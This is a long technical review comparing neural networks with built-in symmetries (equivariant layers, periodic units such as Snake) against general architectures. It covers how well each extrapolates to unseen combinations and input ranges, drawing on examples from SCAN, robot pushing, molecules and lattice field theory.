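# Built-in symmetries or general architectures: which neural networks generalise to unseen combinations and ranges

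## What it means to generalise to unseen combinations and ranges

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs agree with a set of known examples. A network generalises if it also gives correct outputs on new inputs. Most of the theory concerns new inputs that resemble the training examples. Extrapolation, which is harder, means predicting outputs for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. For example, a robot may have to push an object to the left side of a table after demonstrations that all ended on the right.

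Engineers can approach extrapolation in two ways. They can build a known regularity into the network, for instance that rotating a molecule does not change its energy, or that a signal repeats. Or they can use a general architecture and let it learn the regularity from data. Both approaches need something beyond the data, as a simple counting argument shows.

### Why the data alone do not settle the answer

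Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. Suppose the inputs and outputs of a function f are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the training data show that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The task is to predict f(0). Each of the 16 remaining inputs can have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data perfectly. For each possible value of f(0), exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions give that value. If every function was equally likely before the three observations, all 19 values of f(0) are still equally likely after them.

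Most people would guess f(x) = x, which fits all three training points, but so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at the training inputs, and at input 0 the second function gives 9 instead of 0. Restricting the learner to a small family of candidates does not help much. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a family of 361 functions, and so do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include the second function. A learner restricted to either family does well if the true function is in that family and badly if it is in the other. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems gives no reason to prefer one family either, because the same counting argument applies to a sequence of learning problems.

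Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. It can be an explicit prior probability, a penalty on large weights, or part of the architecture, meaning the fixed pattern of computation that the weights fill in. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain that a strong bias usually makes a learner less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, while a mismatched bias rules out good solutions. Every network that predicts anything useful has some inductive bias, including those with general designs, so the dispute is over how much of it people should build in by hand.

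### In distribution, out of support, out of combination

How much the bias matters depends on how far the test lies from the training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) separates the cases by comparing the probability distributions of training and test inputs. In an in-distribution test, the two are the same. In a milder kind of shift, the same inputs remain possible but their frequencies change. If no event is then more than κ times as likely in the test as in training, the expected test error is guaranteed to be at most κ times the expected error under the training distribution.

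That guarantee does not apply when the test contains out-of-support inputs, which come from a region where the training distribution has zero probability, because no finite κ works there. Suppose the training data cover a sine wave only between 20 and 40, a little over three full cycles, and the test covers 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. The true sine fits the training data, but so does a function that follows the sine up to 40 and then continues in a straight line. Netanyahu and colleagues trained ordinary networks on repeating functions with these same training and test ranges. The networks fit the training points but gave wrong values outside the training range.

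The other test concerns unseen combinations, inputs whose parts each occurred in training but never together. For example, three shapes (circle, rectangle, triangle) and four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) make twelve combinations. If we remove red circles from the training images, the network still trains on red triangles and blue circles, and we test whether it can name a red circle. *Complexity Induction* (2026) uses these twelve combinations and holds out two at a time. Correct prediction on unseen combinations is called combinatorial or compositional generalisation.

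An unseen combination is an out-of-support input whose parts each have positive probability in training but whose pairing has zero probability. Definitions vary slightly in strictness. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that training and test share no combinations, and counts only the properties that matter to the task. If the task depends on size, shape and object colour, a small blue cube is a valid test item when training contained none, but a familiar cube in front of an unfamiliar wall is not. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise tests on the pairs that never occurred in training.

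Combinatorial generalisation is attractive because training on a few settings could cover many unseen combinations. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) considers factors that can each be off (0) or on (a). With two factors, the training data contain (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the test is (a, a). With ten factors, there are 1,024 possible settings, and a learner that combined the factors correctly would need to train on only eleven of them (everything off, then each factor on alone) to handle the other 1,013.

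The learner can infer the unseen combination only if the function it is learning has suitable structure. For example, if the function is a sum of one term for each factor, three corners of the square determine the fourth: f(a, a) = f(a, 0) + f(0, a) − f(0, 0). If the factors can interact arbitrarily, the fourth corner can take any value, and the learner must still choose among the 19¹⁵ functions.

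Missing combinations and missing ranges can give quite different results even within one study. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on synthetic pictures. When training covered 25% of the colour and shape pairs, the models drew 38.4% of the held-out pairs correctly; at 75% coverage they drew all of them correctly, with the number of training images held at about 15,000. Asked for arrows at angles outside the training range, models drew nearly every arrow at the nearest angle that training had contained. These are simple pictures and the result need not carry over to other data, but it is a good reason to keep the two tests apart. (They are not wholly separate: Netanyahu and colleagues built their own method on rewriting an out-of-range input as a familiar point plus a familiar difference, which turns a missing range into a missing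 combination.)

### Symmetry in four quarter-turns

The regularities that engineers most often build into networks are symmetries, which group theory describes. A group is a set of transformations that can be composed and undone. For example, rotating a square image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives a group with four members. Any two of these rotations in succession are equivalent to one of the four, and a 270-degree rotation undoes a 90-degree one. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016), which introduced networks with such groups built in, combined these rotations with horizontal and vertical shifts.

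If g is a transformation, gx is the input x after that transformation. The orbit of x is the set of all its transformed versions. Under quarter turns, a photograph of a cat has an orbit of four images, one for each orientation. A plain plus sign in the centre of the frame looks the same after every turn, so its orbit has one member.

A function f is invariant when f(gx) = f(x), meaning that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, the answer to "Does this photograph contain a cat?" should stay the same when the photograph is rotated. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant function as constant on each orbit, the set of all transformed versions of an input. Equivariance is the looser condition f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. If the task is to colour in the cat's pixels, rotating the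 photograph by 90 degrees should rotate the coloured region by 90 degrees too. Invariance is the special case in which the transformation does nothing to the output.

Cohen and Welling argue that equivariance is more useful than invariance inside a network. If a layer discards the orientation of every eye and mouth, later layers cannot determine whether those features are arranged correctly for a face.

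A network has a built-in symmetry when its architecture guarantees invariance or equivariance for every setting of the weights. This guarantee can help the network extrapolate. Suppose all the training photographs are upright, so that photographs turned on their side are out of support. In a network with quarter-turns built in, the output for an upright photograph determines the outputs for its three rotated copies. If the first output is correct, so are the other three, provided that the task really has the symmetry. The guarantee holds only within an orbit, so it doesn't cover changes such as doubling the size of a cat in the photograph.

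### Models that do not enforce the symmetry

An unconstrained model is one whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry under discussion. The simplest example is a multilayer network with ReLU units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function to the total, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer passes its outputs to the next.

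*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows that the ReLU step alone breaks rotational symmetry. Applying ReLU to the point (1, 1) and then a half-turn gives (−1, −1), but applying the half-turn first and then ReLU gives (0, 0).

A transformer, the design behind large language models, represents each item in a collection, such as a word or an atom, as a list of numbers. Its central step, self-attention, computes a weight for every pair of items based on how well their numbers match, and replaces each item's numbers with a weighted average over all the items. A small multilayer network then processes each item, and both steps repeat.

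With data augmentation, a network learns a symmetry from training examples instead of having it built into the architecture. The engineer adds transformed copies of the examples, such as the cat in all four positions. This works with any network and any symmetry group, but Lippmann and Hamprecht stress that the learned symmetry is inexact and may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) explains part of why augmentation helps by treating it as averaging over orbits, which means replacing f(x) with the average of f(gx) over all g. This keeps the overall mean the same but removes the variation within each orbit, so estimates become more stable. The proof assumes that rotated images are already as common as upright ones, so it is an argument about data efficiency. For extrapolation, augmentation has a simpler effect, since adding rotated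 copies to the training set means that rotated photographs of the same kind are no longer outside its support.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, urged the field to make combinatorial generalisation "a top priority". By their account, researchers built structure into their systems when data and computing were expensive, because structure reduces the number of examples needed. Once both became cheap, it was rational to assume as little as possible and train the whole system from raw input to final output, an approach known as end-to-end learning. Critics kept pointing to its weaknesses, such as poor transfer beyond the training conditions and difficulty learning from little experience. Battaglia and colleagues rejected what they called the "false choice" between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning, and proposed combining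 the two in the graph network, which computes over entities and the links between them.

Much of the later discussion follows a two-way division from Netanyahu and colleagues. They distinguish structured networks, which hard-code equivariance or periodicity, from general architectures that seem to show combinatorial generalisation: transformers, graph networks and bilinear models, whose output is the inner product of two separately computed vectors. They object that many of the structured networks require someone to know the symmetry in advance. They also considered it an open question whether transformers can extrapolate in robot manipulation or from modest amounts of data.

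Architectures don't divide cleanly into general ones and ones with built-in symmetries. Graph networks count as general here, yet Battaglia and colleagues presented them as having a strong inductive bias, because relabelling the nodes cannot change what such a network computes. A transformer without positional encodings has the same symmetry under reordering. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) treats symmetries as one class of bias about how entities relate. "General" is therefore best read relative to a particular regularity. For example, a transformer with the reordering symmetry built in is still unconstrained with respect to rotation.

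The best-known case against building knowledge into AI systems is Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation end up well ahead of methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. He claims that built-in knowledge helps in the short term but later holds progress back, and that the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

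Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things to leave out, though the winning networks in its computer vision example kept convolution (the same small filter applied at every position of an image) and "certain kinds of invariances". Ebtekar and colleagues observe that designs with still weaker built-in structure have since largely displaced convolutional networks. This supports Sutton on where the field has gone, but it is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because a model can win on ordinary photographs without being tested on orientations missing from its training data. In September 2026, Lippmann and Hamprecht reviewed the evidence on rotations, found it conflicting, and advised against any blanket rule for or against built-in symmetry.

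The camps part on five questions:

1. Can a general network learn a symmetry from some objects and apply it to others that training showed in only one position?
2. Does training on more varied combinations do the work of built-in structure? The jump from 38.4% to 100% on colours and shapes suggests that it sometimes can.
3. Does the advantage of built-in symmetry last as data and computing grow? A symmetry might only lower the error by a constant factor, or it might also change the scaling exponent, the power at which error falls as data, parameters or compute grow.
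4. What do working models of molecules, materials and particles show, in fields where some symmetries are exact and data can be costly?
5. What does a wrong symmetry cost? A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a digit reader with half-turn invariance built in can never tell them apart, however much data it gets.

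## The case for building in equivariance

A built-in symmetry carries a correct answer from one input to every transformed version of it, and a line of algebra shows why. Let t be the target function, which gives the correct outputs, and let f be the network. Suppose that both are equivariant, so that t(gx) = g t(x) and f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in the group, and that g acts linearly on the outputs, as a rotation does. The network's error on a transformed input is then

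f(gx) − t(gx) = g f(x) − g t(x) = g (f(x) − t(x)).

The error on gx is the error on x transformed by g. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so under them the error has the same size everywhere on an orbit, and fitting one training example also fits all its transformed versions. This holds for any weights, so even an untrained network is equally inaccurate at every orientation. The argument requires the target to have the same symmetry, because otherwise the error on gx need not be the transformed error on x.

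The engineering problem is to find layers that satisfy f(gx) = g f(x) for every setting of the weights and can still express useful functions.

### A convolution on a ring of four numbers

Take a signal of four numbers arranged in a ring, x = (3, 1, 0, 2), with positions numbered 0 to 3. The group consists of the four cyclic shifts. A group convolution slides a filter w around the ring and computes, at each position g,

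y(g) = Σₕ x(h) w(h − g),

where h − g wraps around the ring. With the filter w = (1, 2, 0, 0), each output is the number at that position plus twice the next one:

- y(0) = 3 + 2·1 = 5
- y(1) = 1 + 2·0 = 1
- y(2) = 0 + 2·2 = 4
- y(3) = 2 + 2·3 = 8

Shifting the signal one place to the right gives (2, 3, 1, 0). The same filter then produces (8, 5, 1, 4), which is the old output (5, 1, 4, 8) shifted one place to the right. This works for any signal and filter. If x′(h) = x(h − s) is the signal shifted by s places, its output at g is Σₕ x(h − s) w(h − g). Renaming h − s as k turns this into Σₖ x(k) w(k − (g − s)), which is y(g − s). For other groups, g⁻¹h replaces h − g and the proof is the same.

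Written as a matrix, the layer looks like this:

| | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y(0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y(1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| y(2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y(3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An unconstrained linear layer from four numbers to four numbers has 16 free weights. This one has four, each used four times. Every linear map that commutes with the shifts has this form, because its output for (1, 0, 0, 0) determines its outputs for the other three signals with a single 1. Applying ReLU to the outputs preserves equivariance here, since a shift moves numbers without changing them. Summing the outputs then makes the result invariant, so both versions of the signal give 18.

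Designers can easily break the symmetry by accident. Many image networks use a stride, keeping only every second or fourth output to save computation. With a stride of two, the original signal gives (5, 4) and the shifted one gives (8, 1), which is not a shifted copy of (5, 4). Bulusu, Favoni and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks*, prove that such a layer is equivariant only under shifts by multiples of its stride. They note that AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, loses exact shift equivariance in its first layer, which has a stride of four. Many convolutional networks, the standard example of built-in symmetry, therefore have it only approximately.

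### Vectors, invariants and standard poses

Rotations in space are harder to handle than shifts because they change the numbers themselves. Lippmann and Hamprecht sort physical quantities by how they transform under a rotation matrix R. A scalar such as mass or energy stays the same, a vector v such as a force becomes Rv, and a tensor T such as the inertia of a rigid body becomes RTRᵀ. If an ordinary layer takes in two forces and a mass as seven plain numbers and outputs three numbers, it can mix the inputs in any proportion, and the outputs do not rotate as a vector should.

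An equivariant layer keeps track of these types. It can multiply a whole vector by a number and add vectors, but it cannot weight a vector's horizontal component differently from its vertical one. In a design called Vector Neurons, each unit holds a vector instead of a number. A layer forms weighted sums of its input vectors, and its nonlinear step scales each vector by a factor computed from inner products. No setting of the weights can break the symmetry, so training cannot break it. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained such a network with three different optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights), and the network's departure from equivariance stayed near one part in a million with all three. An ordinary layer that started out symmetric drifted away from the symmetry during training.

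More expressive networks also carry tensors from layer to layer. They combine features with a tensor product, which multiplies every component of one feature by every component of another and sorts the results by type. Two vectors in space give nine products, which regroup into one scalar (the inner product), one vector (the cross product), and five numbers that form a symmetric tensor. In networks for molecules, one feature describes an atom and the other describes the direction to its neighbour. The sorting uses fixed coefficients, so the network learns only how much to weight each combination. Tensor products take a lot of computation.

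Restricting a layer too much can exclude maps that the symmetry allows. In the plane, turning every vector by 90 degrees commutes with all rotations, but a Vector Neuron layer cannot make this turn because it only multiplies vectors by numbers. Wang chose two-dimensional tasks that do not need it.

Another construction gives the network only quantities that the group leaves unchanged. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have inner product 1, and a quarter-turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose inner product is also 1. Any network whose inputs are inner products, distances and angles is invariant, whatever its architecture. To produce a vector, the network can output a weighted sum of the input vectors, with weights computed from the inner products. Every vector-valued function of a set of vectors has this form if it is equivariant under all rotations and reflections, so in principle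 the construction can represent any such function.

Canonicalisation leaves the network alone and standardises its input. A procedure finds the transformation c(x) that takes a standard pose to x. The model undoes that transformation, applies an ordinary network φ, and transforms the answer back:

f(x) = c(x) φ(c(x)⁻¹x).

If c(gx) = g c(x), the network φ receives the same input for x and gx, and the final output for gx is g applied to the output for x. On the ring, one could shift each signal until its largest entry comes first, so that (3, 1, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 1, 0) both reach φ as (3, 1, 0, 2). This method is unstable when entries tie for largest. The signal (3, 1, 3, 0) has two equally good standard poses, and a tiny amount of noise can switch it from one to the other. Frame averaging avoids this by running the network on every candidate pose and averaging the results. In the extreme case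 it averages over the whole group, which makes any network equivariant but requires one run for each group member.

*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) gives each atom in a molecule its own standard pose, based on its surroundings, and converts directional information whenever one atom passes a message to another. On QM9, a standard dataset of molecular properties, the resulting models ran at 3.3 to 4.5 iterations per second, against 0.8 for Equiformer, a widely used network built on tensor products, but they were somewhat less accurate. For example, the best version's average error on the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital was 19.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, against 14 for Equiformer.

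### How many examples a symmetry saves

If one example serves for its whole orbit, a symmetric model might need fewer examples by a factor of up to the size of the group. Earlier theory gave only worst-case bounds, so it remained possible that ordinary training could find symmetric solutions without built-in symmetry, which would then add nothing. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) derived the exact gain for simple models in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*.

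Their argument splits any predictor f into two parts. The symmetric part is the average of g⁻¹f(gx) over the group, and the remainder, f⊥, averages to zero. For example, a rotation-invariant function in the plane can depend only on the distance r from the origin, while r³ cos θ averages to zero over a full turn and so belongs entirely to the remainder. If the target is equivariant, it has no remainder. If the inputs are also equally common in every orientation, the two parts are orthogonal, and replacing f by its symmetric part lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of f⊥. This holds for any predictor, so averaging a trained neural network in this way cannot increase its expected squared error, provided that the symmetry is real.

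The size of f⊥ after training depends on the model, and Elesedy and Zaidi calculate it for linear regression. The ring again serves as an example, with a linear target that commutes with shifts, random Gaussian inputs, and noise of variance σ² on each output. Ordinary least squares on n examples (n > 5) has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of 16σ²/(n − 5), where 16 is the number of free weights. Enforcing the symmetry removes the 12 directions that violate it and reduces this error to 4σ²/(n − 5). The unconstrained model needs about four times as many examples to do equally well, a factor equal to the size of the group.

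The reduction in error depends on how many directions in weight space the symmetry rules out, and its match with the size of the group is special to this example. Suppose a linear function of ten inputs must be invariant under every reordering of them. The group has 3,628,800 members, but the symmetry only forces the ten weights to be equal, so the error from noise falls tenfold. If the symmetry is instead a reflection that flips the sign of the first input, the group has two members, and the error falls by only a tenth because the symmetry removes one of the ten weights.

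Averaging a fitted model over all reorderings of its inputs also reduces error when the data have no noise. With ten inputs, full reordering symmetry and five examples, least squares leaves an expected error of 50% of the target's variance. Elesedy and Zaidi's formula implies that averaging lowers this to about 29%.

Real networks are not linear, and experiments on them give conflicting results. In one of Wang's synthetic tests, an equivariant network trained on 32 examples had a lower error (0.210) than an ordinary network trained on 512 (0.233). The test favoured the equivariant network, because a frozen network from the same equivariant family generated the correct answers. Gerhartz and colleagues compared their equivariant molecular models with versions that learned rotations through data augmentation. With little data, the augmented models had the lower error, although the equivariant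 ones improved faster as data grew. This contradicts the usual expectation that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, like the averaging argument for data augmentation, assumes that training covers all orientations equally, so it concerns efficiency and not extrapolation. When training covers only some orientations, even four or ten times as many examples from those orientations would not determine an unconstrained model's outputs at the others.

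### Rotations missing from the training data

Wang tested this case with models that predict what happens next in a physical scene. One test used PushT, a simulator in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Wang trained the models on scenes within a limited range of orientations, such as a 90-degree wedge, then tested them on held-out scenes rotated outside that range. Error is measured relative to predicting that nothing moves, which scores 1, and lower is better.

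With the simulator's full state as input, the equivariant model's error was about 0.0105 at every orientation. The ordinary network's error rose from 0.017 at familiar orientations to 0.269 at the worst unfamiliar one, a factor of 16. Wang also trained models that first compress the scene into a learned internal description (a latent state) and predict there. Over five training runs, the ordinary network's error rose by a median factor of 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three, while the equivariant model's error stayed flat.

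The factor of 12.7 is weaker evidence than the full-state comparison, in which both models had learned the task. In the two-dimensional run for which Wang lists absolute errors, the ordinary network's error was 1.14 even at familiar orientations, which is worse than predicting no motion.

At unfamiliar orientations, the ordinary network still tolerably predicted the position of the pusher, which responds almost linearly to the robot's commands (an error of 0.089). But its error for the direction the block points rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The equivariant model's error for the block's direction was 0.563 at every orientation, which is consistent but not especially good.

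In general, the guarantee makes the error uniform but not necessarily small. In three dimensions with 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43 at every orientation, a level Wang calls only moderate.

The same pattern appeared in recordings from a real robot arm. Wang used 1,240 one-step movements from 40 episodes, in nearly all of which the arm pointed roughly downwards. On held-out recordings in their original orientation, the equivariant and ordinary models had similar errors (0.003 and 0.004). When Wang randomly rotated the data, the equivariant model's error stayed the same, while the ordinary model's rose elevenfold, even though it had 4.5 times as many weights. Because Wang rotated the recordings, not the robot, the test covers the geometry of the arm's motion but not everything that would change for a physical arm in a new position.

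None of these ordinary networks had seen rotated training data. When Wang added rotated copies covering the whole group, the ratio between unfamiliar and familiar orientations fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which closed most of the gap. This is the most serious objection to using the experiment as a case for special architectures, because anyone who knows the group well enough to build it in can also use it for augmentation. Built-in equivariance still has the advantage of being exact, which matters when small errors accumulate over many steps.

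Whether the symmetry holds exactly also depends on the rest of the system. In 48 simulated pushing tasks, Wang combined each model with a planner that chose the robot's actions. With a planner that treated all directions alike, rotating the task left the equivariant model's final block angle error unchanged, while the ordinary network's error grew by 3.7 degrees on average. With a planner that limited horizontal and vertical movements separately, so the allowed actions formed a square instead of a disc, individual results for the equivariant model changed by up to 34 degrees, with no consistent increase or decrease.

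### Swapping words in commands

Symmetries can also exist outside geometry. In *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) proposed that compositional generalisation in language is a form of equivariance. They tested the idea on SCAN, a benchmark by Lake and Baroni (2018) in which a model translates simple commands into actions, such as "walk and jump twice" into WALK JUMP JUMP.

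SCAN has several splits, or ways of dividing its commands between training and test. In the Add jump split, training contains "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test uses it in phrases such as "jump twice" and "jump left". The Around right split withholds the combination "around right" from training. The Length split tests on longer sequences than training contains, and the Simple split is random. Standard recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, did well on random splits but failed badly when the test differed systematically from training.

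The group for Add jump is a cycle of the four verbs: walk becomes look, look becomes run, run becomes jump, and jump becomes walk. The same cycle acts on the four output actions. If the network is equivariant and translates "walk twice" correctly, it must also translate "jump twice" correctly. Gordon and colleagues replaced the parts of a recurrent network with group convolutions. Their network represents each word as a table of features with one row for each member of the group. Swapping one verb for another only reorders the rows, just as shifting the signal moved numbers around the ring. The output layer then turns the reordered rows into the swapped action.

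In *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, White and Cotterell (2022) list scores for this model, their own model and two models without a built-in word group. Of these two, the one by Russin and colleagues (2019) processes syntax and meaning separately, and the one by Liu and colleagues (2020) has a memory and learns by reinforcement to identify the function each phrase expresses. The figures are percentages of test commands translated correctly.

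| Model | Simple | Add jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | 100.0 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| White and Cotterell | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.5 |
| Russin and colleagues | 100.0 | 91.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Scores on Length are low because the group only swaps verbs, which never changes the number of words in a command. The guarantee therefore does not cover the longer commands.

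White and Cotterell's improvement comes from enlarging the orbits. In "walk after run", each verb could be any of four, which gives 16 commands. But the cycle changes both verbs together, so the orbit contains only four of the 16. White and Cotterell's model links each output word to one input word. The part that chooses the links receives only word classes, such as "verb after verb", and the part that translates individual words is equivariant. Once the model has learned the correct links, each verb can change independently, and a command with N verbs has up to 4ᴺ versions. During training, the 16 commands began as four sets of four, with equal probabilities within each set, and then merged into a single set of 16. The architecture alone guarantees only the sets of four, because the merger depends on the model learning the correct links.

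These results depend heavily on what the designers supplied. To define the group, they must specify which words are verbs and list the input and output verbs in matching order. Once the network learns that "walk" means WALK, it follows that "jump" means JUMP, which is much of what the Add jump split was meant to test. White and Cotterell call the need to specify the group a key limitation and say that it makes such networks hard to apply outside artificial datasets.

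Some later work gets the same swaps from data. Andreas's method in *Good Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* finds sentence templates that recur in the training data and fills them with fragments that appeared in similar contexts, so nobody has to list the verbs. But *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports that another study applied the method to a different task with largely negative results.

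Other researchers have added word symmetry to pretrained models. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) makes a pretrained network equivariant during fine-tuning and tests it on Add jump and Around right. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) explains that such methods had been limited to small groups because they average over every member. It introduces a design that needs less computation and tests it on new SCAN splits with a group of eight. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reuses the model of Gordon and colleagues with eight verbs instead of four. It also notes that a 2023 model by Lake and Baroni does well on SCAN by training on automatically generated examples in which words have different meanings, which teaches verb equivariance without building it into the architecture. These tests still use small vocabularies with word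 classes that people can write down in full.

### Inputs on a new orbit

A rotation about the origin changes a point's angle but not its distance r from the origin. If a rotation-invariant network trains on points at angle zero with r between 1 and 2, the symmetry determines its outputs on the whole ring between those distances. At r = 3, the network must extrapolate in r like any other. The same applies to a molecule with a bond stretched beyond the training range, because rotations don't change bond lengths. New shapes, sizes and energies also usually lie on new orbits, meaning that the symmetry can't produce them from the training examples.

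New arrangements of familiar objects can also fall outside the guarantee. Wang considered scenes with several objects that push one another. Rotating the whole scene is still a symmetry, but rotating one object alone changes how it interacts with the others, so a network has to learn from data how to handle the new arrangement. The two verbs in "walk after run" posed a similar difficulty, but verbs in SCAN do not interact, and White and Cotterell could separate them.

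Bulusu and colleagues tested how well networks extrapolate to new sizes and physical conditions in lattice field theory, where physicists represent a quantum field by numbers on a grid. Their grid wraps around at the edges, so shifting it changes nothing physical. They compared three kinds of convolutional network. The equivariant networks used a stride of one and averaged over all positions at the end. The strided networks also averaged at the end but skipped positions in earlier layers. The flattening networks gave each position its own weights in the final layers, which tied them to one grid size.

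The task was to predict the density of particles and the average squared strength of the field. All training data came from a 60×4 grid at one value, 1.05, of the chemical potential, which controls how many particles the system tends to contain. The equivariant networks remained accurate on grids of up to 200×10. The likely reason is that small filters and a final average work the same way on a grid of any size. The orbit guarantee cannot explain this result, because no shift turns a 60×4 grid into a 200×10 one. The strided networks, which also have small filters and a final average, transferred across sizes about equally well, although they started from a higher error. They failed noticeably only on the 100×5 grid, where a stride of two discarded a fifth of the data.

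The networks also had to handle different chemical potentials. Between 0.91 and 1.05, the equivariant networks did much better than the other two kinds, and augmenting the training data with shifted copies hardly helped those two. But much of this test was not extrapolation, because the grids generated at 1.05 vary enough to cover most of the values found at lower chemical potentials. The exception was the smallest values, which were missing from training. Only some of the strided networks succeeded on those.

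A second task was to count broken lines of flux, which physicists call open worms. The networks trained on 8×8 grids with either zero or five worms, and the test used up to ten worms on grids of up to 64×64. Designs were selected by their error on held-out data that resembled the training set. On the test, the selected equivariant design had a mean squared error of about 0.001, and the selected strided design had an error of 4.4. But another strided design, which this method did not select, had a mean error of 0.004 with only 132 weights, and its two best training runs beat every equivariant network by almost a factor of ten.

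The advantage of equivariance shrank at chemical potentials above the training value (1.1 to 1.5). At 1.5, the equivariant networks still had the lowest mean and median errors, but the most accurate individual network was a strided one.

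## The case for building in periodicity

A function has period T if f(x + T) = f(x) for every x. It is therefore invariant under shifts by whole multiples of T, and the orbit of an input x under these shifts contains x + T, x + 2T, x − T and so on. Each orbit extends along the whole line, whereas the orbits of a rotation stay at a fixed distance from the origin. One full cycle of training data therefore determines the function at every input, provided that the network has the right period. If its period is 1% too long, its output is half a cycle out of step after 50 cycles.

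### Why ordinary networks cannot continue a wave

Consider a network with three ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2).

Between 0 and 3 the network traces a triangle wave, rising to 1 at x = 1, falling to 0 at x = 2 and rising to 1 again at x = 3. Each unit bends the line once, and the last bend is at x = 2, so the line keeps rising after that. At x = 10 the triangle wave equals 0, but the network gives 10 − 18 + 16 = 8.

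Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that when the input to a ReLU network of fixed size is zu, where u is a fixed direction and z grows, the output approaches a straight line in z whose slope and intercept depend only on u. The proof works layer by layer. The total input to each first-layer unit is a straight line in z, so beyond some distance its sign stops changing and the unit stays either on or off. The next layer therefore also receives straight lines, and the same argument applies. With tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, the output approaches a constant. The proof uses only the activation's behaviour far from zero, so it also covers variants such as Leaky ReLU and Swish.

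The theorem describes behaviour in the limit, and a large network could in principle contain enough bends to continue a wave for another ten cycles. But a bend outside the training range doesn't change the training error, so reducing that error doesn't move the bend to the right place. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks of 512 hidden units to samples of simple functions between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the outputs of the ReLU networks diverged towards infinity and those of the tanh networks levelled off, whatever the true function did.

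### Fourier features, sine units and Snake

Engineers can build periodicity into a network's input or its units. Fourier features replace the input x with the pair (sin(2πx/T), cos(2πx/T)), a point on a circle, and an ordinary network takes that pair as its input. Since x and x + T map to the same point, the output repeats exactly for every setting of the weights. This is a built-in symmetry in the full sense, but the designer must know T.

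A sine unit computes sin(wx + b) instead of ReLU(wx + b). The designer assumes only that something repeats, and training must find the frequency w. The architecture does not guarantee that the network's output is periodic. For example, a sum of sines with frequencies 1 and √2 never repeats exactly.

Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, which is a straight line with a ripple of period π/a. It suits data with both a trend and a cycle. They argued that plain sine units have performed poorly because they are hard to optimise, since sine's rises and falls create infinitely many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves). Snake never goes down, because its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. For periodic tasks they recommend values of a between 5 and 50. With a = 10, a Snake network fitted to sin(x) continued the wave at the right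 frequency but a slightly wrong height.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function on the entire real line. They call this a universal extrapolation theorem. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) measured how much the input representation alone affects extrapolation. They trained the same tanh network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With x as input, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. With (sin x, cos x) as input, its error was 0.3% in both. The second task was easy, because one of the inputs, sin x, was already the answer.

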